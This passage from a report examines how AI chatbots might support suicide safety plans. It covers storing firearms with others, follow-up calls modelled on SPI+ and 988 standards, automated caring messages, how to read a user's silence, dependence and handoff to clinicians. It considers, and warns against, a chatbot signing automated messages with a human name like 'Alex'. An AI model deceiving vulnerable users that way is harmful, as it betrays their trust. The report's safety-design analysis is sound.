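Not everyone will want to ask a relative to store their firearm. Lock to Live selected "friends or family" as a storage option by default, and ten participants removed it. Anestis and colleagues cite surveys in which 41 per cent of firearm owners and their families would consider storing a firearm with a dealer in at least some circumstances, and 34 per cent with the police. The rules on who may hold someone else's firearm vary between American states, so a chatbot should direct the user to an official local source rather than rely on its training data.

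After Saturday, the chatbot can ask whether his brother came, but it will have only the user's word. A photograph would show only one shelf at one moment, and asking for one could lead him to handle the things he is trying to avoid. The plan should record "agreed", "user says done" and "helper confirmed" separately. With the user's permission, a service could send the helper a link to confirm that the step is done.

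The chatbot also can't judge whether his brother is fit for the task. The brother might drink heavily, be suicidal himself or give in after one angry phone call. If a user names a violent partner, handing that partner a firearm could put the user in greater danger. The chatbot should ask about these risks before it drafts the message.

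## Follow-up after the crisis

Once his brother has taken the items away, the football fan from the earlier example has a complete safety plan, but parts of it will soon go out of date. He may fall out with Sam or lose interest in the phone-in. In SPI+, someone phones the patient over the following weeks to deal with such changes. A chatbot can send a message at any hour for almost nothing, but it can't easily tell what a missing reply means.

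### What happens on the calls

Stanley, Chaudhury and colleagues (2016), in *An Emergency Department Intervention and Follow-Up to Reduce Suicide Risk*, describe the calls in the Veterans Affairs programme. On the first call, the caller:

1. asks about the patient's mood and assesses suicide risk
2. asks whether the patient is following the advice on further treatment
3. works on anything that stands in the way of treatment
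4. reviews the safety plan and revises it if necessary

The calls continue weekly until the patient's first outpatient appointment. Within a week after that appointment, the caller phones again to ask how it went and address anything that might keep the patient from going back. The paper allows seven days for the first call, while reports of the later comparison give 72 hours.

In the jail trial by Weinstock and colleagues, the clinician who held the planning session also made the calls, so participants didn't have to start again with a stranger. Veterans seem to have been easier to reach, since MDedge reports an average of 7.2 calls in interim data from the veterans' programme, compared with 2.4 in the jail trial.

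Stanley and colleagues also interviewed 100 of the veterans. When asked what had helped about the calls, 75 mentioned having someone check in regularly and 58 mentioned feeling cared for. Only 12 mentioned encouragement to use the plan, and only a third remembered reviewing it on the phone. This was a convenience sample, so it may include too many satisfied patients. Still, a chatbot could follow the agenda of these calls exactly and fail to provide what the veterans valued most, a person who cared enough to call.

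Reminders from another person may also help people keep using the plan. Brown, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, randomised 64 young LGBTQ adults to the SPI alone or the SPI with an app and six sessions with a peer mentor. The mentors began each session by asking whether participants had used their plan and what had got in the way. After two months, 39 per cent of the mentored group reported using the plan monthly, compared with 15 per cent of those given the SPI alone. A chatbot could ask the same questions, but the trial can't show whether the app or the mentors accounted for the higher use.

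### Who is accountable for a missed call

A follow-up call can fail because nobody makes it or because the patient doesn't answer, and American crisis lines have rules for both. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires centres to offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The first should take place 24 to 72 hours after the original contact, and the centre must make at least three attempts to reach the person. 988 Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2023) adds that at least one attempt should be on a different day.

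Crisis centres are accountable for trying to follow up, but not indefinitely. In its *Crisis Center Guidance* (2022), the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline told centres to set a maximum number of attempts and then assume that the person no longer wished to take part. That is a reasonable way to close a file, but it doesn't establish that the person is safe. The public also can't easily check whether centres make the calls. Behavioral Health Link, a crisis service provider with an interest in the subject, reports in *988's Vital Missing Piece* that no state or federal public dashboard covers follow-up.

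Suicide prevention coordinators at Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres must contact veterans whom the Veterans Crisis Line refers to them, according to the department's inspector general (VA OIG).

Some research teams also decide in advance what happens when a participant can't be reached. In the Malawian protocol in *Assessing suicidality during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a research assistant who gets no answer calls the participant's contact person, then informs the study coordinator if that fails too. *Deprexis for Veteran Depression* describes a trial of a digital programme in which any report of suicidal thoughts triggered an automatic email to staff, who telephoned within one business day. A chatbot company would likewise need to make a person responsible for following up on automatic alerts, because the chatbot can't be held accountable if nobody calls.

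### What a chatbot would need

To imitate these calls, a chatbot needs four things. Current products have parts of them:

| What follow-up needs | Closest feature in current products | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the plan | Memory across chats in ChatGPT and Claude | An exact copy of the plan, with the date of the last change |
| Permission to write first | Messages that a ChatGPT user schedules; calls, texts and emails from Sona's clinicians | Check-ins offered as part of a safety plan |
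| A way to notice silence | Apparently none | A rule for what follows a missed check-in |
| Someone to tell | ChatGPT's trusted contact, Meta's parental alerts and Sona's clinicians | An alert that silence can trigger, not only a worrying conversation or questionnaire |

A chatbot's general memory isn't enough for a safety plan, because it may keep only a summary or an old version. If the divorced father had removed his girlfriend from his plan, a chatbot using the old version might suggest that he call her during an argument. The service should store the approved plan as a separate record, load it word for word, and let the user correct or delete it.

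To get permission for follow-up, a company could adapt the 988 Lifeline's consent form. The form covers the best days and times to call, whether the counsellor may leave a message, and what to do if someone else answers. A chatbot could similarly ask what a notification may reveal and whether anyone else uses the device. Under the 2023 guidance, counsellors should also explain when the follow-up will end.

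In the trial described in *Precision computerised cognitive behavioural therapy (cCBT) for adolescents with depression*, a human coach sends a reminder if a participant hasn't finished a module within seven days. Software could easily do the same after a missed check-in, but deciding what to do after the reminder is much harder.

American users have a simpler option because 988 centres must offer follow-up. If a chatbot persuades a user to contact 988, the user may also get two later conversations with a trained person. The chatbot should tell the user to expect this offer, since it is a good reason to call even if the worst has passed. According to the 2023 guidance, follow-up is mainly by telephone, which may put off people who prefer to text.

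### Caring messages

Caring contacts, a lighter form of follow-up, are short messages that express concern and ask for nothing in return. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto began by sending letters to patients who had left a psychiatric hospital and then refused or dropped out of treatment. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* reports that Motto and Bostrom found significantly fewer suicides among those who received the letters. 988 Lifeline's guidance cites the same study but wrongly describes the letters as telephone calls.

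Later trials, which have also used postcards, emails and texts, have had less clear results. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* describes some reduction in self-reported suicide attempts over a year, but mixed results for suicide deaths and hospital visits for self-harm. Motto's patients had little other care, so a letter may have made more difference to them than it would to someone who already sees a therapist. If so, caring messages might suit chatbot users who have declined every referral, but no trial has tested this.

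Hospitals have already automated some of these messages:

- *SMS SOS*, an Australian trial protocol, schedules nine automated texts over 12 months. They express concern and give crisis numbers, and the first one explains that patients can't reply.
- In the French trial described in *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention*, patients receive a text 48 hours after discharge, then on days 8 and 15, then monthly for six months. Each text names the patient's doctor and gives a local crisis number.
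- *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* combines 28 to 30 preprogrammed texts with a system that lets staff type individual replies.

A chatbot could easily send messages like these, but they might not have the same effect. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* states that the method assumes a human in the loop and isn't meant to run automatically. The 13 messages a year arrive at varying times so that they don't seem mechanical, and the sample messages come from someone called Alex. If the benefit depends on knowing that a person has thought of you, a chatbot can't provide it honestly. Signing an automated message "Alex" might preserve the effect for a while, but the user could feel badly betrayed on finding out.

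SPARC, an American trial comparing telephone and text follow-up, bears on how much human contact is necessary. The texts are caring messages that participants can answer. According to Syfrah, the calls generally come on days 3, 7, 14, 30, 60 and 90, and include a brief risk assessment, a review of the plan and referrals if needed. Radin, Shaw and colleagues explain in *Comparative effectiveness of safety planning intervention with instrumental support calls (ISC)* that the state suicide hotline delivers both kinds of follow-up. The main outcome is suicidal ideation and behaviour at six months. If the texts work as well as the calls, a service could follow up many more people with the same staff, but hotline staff would still have to answer the replies.

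AFSP's *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care* describes a trial for 894 adults and adolescents that tests whether caring texts work better when recipients can reply. The researchers expect that they will. A chatbot can answer every reply immediately, but the trial doesn't test whether an answer from software helps.

### When the user goes silent

As *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt* explains, caring contacts don't require a response, so the sender can infer very little from silence. A check-in differs because the sender wants an answer. A company should decide which kind of message it is sending. If the chatbot writes "no need to reply", it can't then treat silence as a warning sign.

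Even when the chatbot has asked for a reply, silence has many possible causes:

| What has happened | What the company may see |
|---|---|
| The user feels better and has moved on | An unanswered message |
| The user has opened a new account | No activity on the old one |
| The user has deleted the app | A notice that the app is no longer on the phone |
| The user is in hospital or staying with family | An unanswered message |
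| The user has lost the phone | An undelivered or unanswered message |
| The user has died | An unanswered message |

Deleting the app is the only event here that the company may be able to detect, but the user could have done so because they recovered, were annoyed or had given up on help. A clinician who gets no answer can call a relative or check whether the patient came to an appointment. The company may have nobody to ask, and a user who returns with a different email address looks like a new person.

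The jail trial suggests that people who don't respond to follow-up are usually still alive, even in a group at very high risk. Of the 655 people released, 62 never completed a follow-up interview. Sixteen of the 655 died within a year, three of them by suicide. Even if all 16 were among the 62, about three-quarters of the 62 were still alive. But the researchers had hospital records for everyone and searched state and national death records, and the manner of ten of the deaths was still undetermined. A chatbot company would normally have none of these records, so it might never learn that a user had died.

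An alarm after every missed message would therefore be wrong most of the time. Suppose a safe user misses any given weekly check-in 30 per cent of the time. If the chatbot alerts someone after two misses in a row, the chance of a false alarm within four weeks is about 22 per cent. Waiting for three misses cuts the chance to about 5 per cent, but a user in danger then waits another week. This calculation treats each miss as independent, although a busy or unhappy week could easily lead to several.

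The best solution is for the user to decide beforehand what silence should mean. The football fan might agree to a check-in every Monday for four weeks, which he can answer with one tap. He chooses what should happen if he misses two: nothing, a call from a trained person, or a message to his brother. With his brother's agreement, he picks the last and approves the wording:

> This is an automated message. Your brother asked us to tell you if he missed two check-ins in a row, and he has. It may mean nothing, but please ring him today.

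The message leaves open whether he is in danger, and his brother can find out with one call. If he chooses "nothing", the chatbot should tell him plainly that nobody will look for him if he goes quiet. Either way, weekly check-ins are far too infrequent to catch a crisis that lasts minutes, so he still needs the emergency contacts in his plan.

A company could also pay people to follow up. If one in ten of the roughly 1.35 million weekly ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent agreed to check-ins, and 58 per cent didn't answer, staff would have about 78,000 people to contact each week. The 58 per cent is only a rough guide, because it is the share of users that Sona's clinicians failed to reach in July. Spending ten minutes on each person would take about 370 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but the staff would need telephone numbers and many calls would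 still go unanswered.

### The risk of relying on the chatbot

Regular messages could also make the user more attached to the chatbot. In the interviews, veterans most valued the feeling that someone cared and kept checking on them. If a chatbot gives a lonely person that feeling every week, they could come to find it easier than any of their relationships with people.

The evidence for this risk is indirect. It includes the reports of dependence described earlier and the finding that most Sona users who didn't answer a clinician's call later went back to the chatbot. That finding could mean that the chatbot maintains contact with people whom clinicians would otherwise lose, or that it makes avoiding clinicians easier. No trial appears to have tested whether unprompted messages from a chatbot increase dependence.

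Existing follow-up programmes limit this risk by spacing their calls further apart, as SPARC does, or by ending them once the patient is in treatment, as Veterans Affairs does. A chatbot's check-ins should also become less frequent and have an end date, which the user can extend after a new crisis. Each check-in should ask about the people in the plan, such as whether the trainee teacher saw her sister, and should let the user end it with one tap. Companies have a commercial reason to bring people back to their apps, so they shouldn't count longer chats after a check-in as a success.

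### Giving the plan to the user's clinician

Follow-up would depend less on the chatbot if the user's own clinician had the plan. This reverses the usual handoff, because the chatbot starts the work and a clinician takes over. The clinician can assess risk properly, question a doubtful contact listed in the plan and put a copy in the medical record. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* found that 10 of 16 interventions included follow-up contact, typically from the clinician who had discharged the young person.

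Before the company sends a safety plan to a clinician, the user would have to agree to the recipient and to the specific document being sent. Someone may want their therapist to see the plan but not the conversation behind it, or may not want later changes sent automatically. The company then needs to match the user to the right patient, which is risky when it has only an account name, and to send the plan in a format the clinic's record system accepts. A plan that arrives on a Friday night may sit unread until Monday while the user believes the clinician knows about the crisis. The chatbot should therefore show whether the clinic has only received the plan or a clinician has reviewed it.

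No chatbot company appears to offer this, and even Sona lacks the necessary link to outside health records. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention* describes the closest precedent, a trial without a chatbot in which CareSource, an American insurer, tells mental health agencies when one of their recent clients has been in jail. The agencies also receive training in the SPI and instructions for getting back in touch with clients. About 6,000 clients of 12 agencies are in this part of the trial. CareSource can do this because it already knows who its subscribers are and which agencies have treated them, whereas a chatbot company would have to ask its users for this information.

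For now, users can take the plan to an appointment themselves. A chatbot could produce a single page with the date, the plan, the steps the user has tried and whether each one helped. It should mark any entries that the chatbot suggested, so the clinician knows which ones to question first. The chatbot can also offer to send a reminder, because many people miss the appointment. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages* cites research in which 42 per cent of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment after leaving hospital. If the clinician already has the plan, a missed appointment at least gives someone who knows the patient a reason to call.
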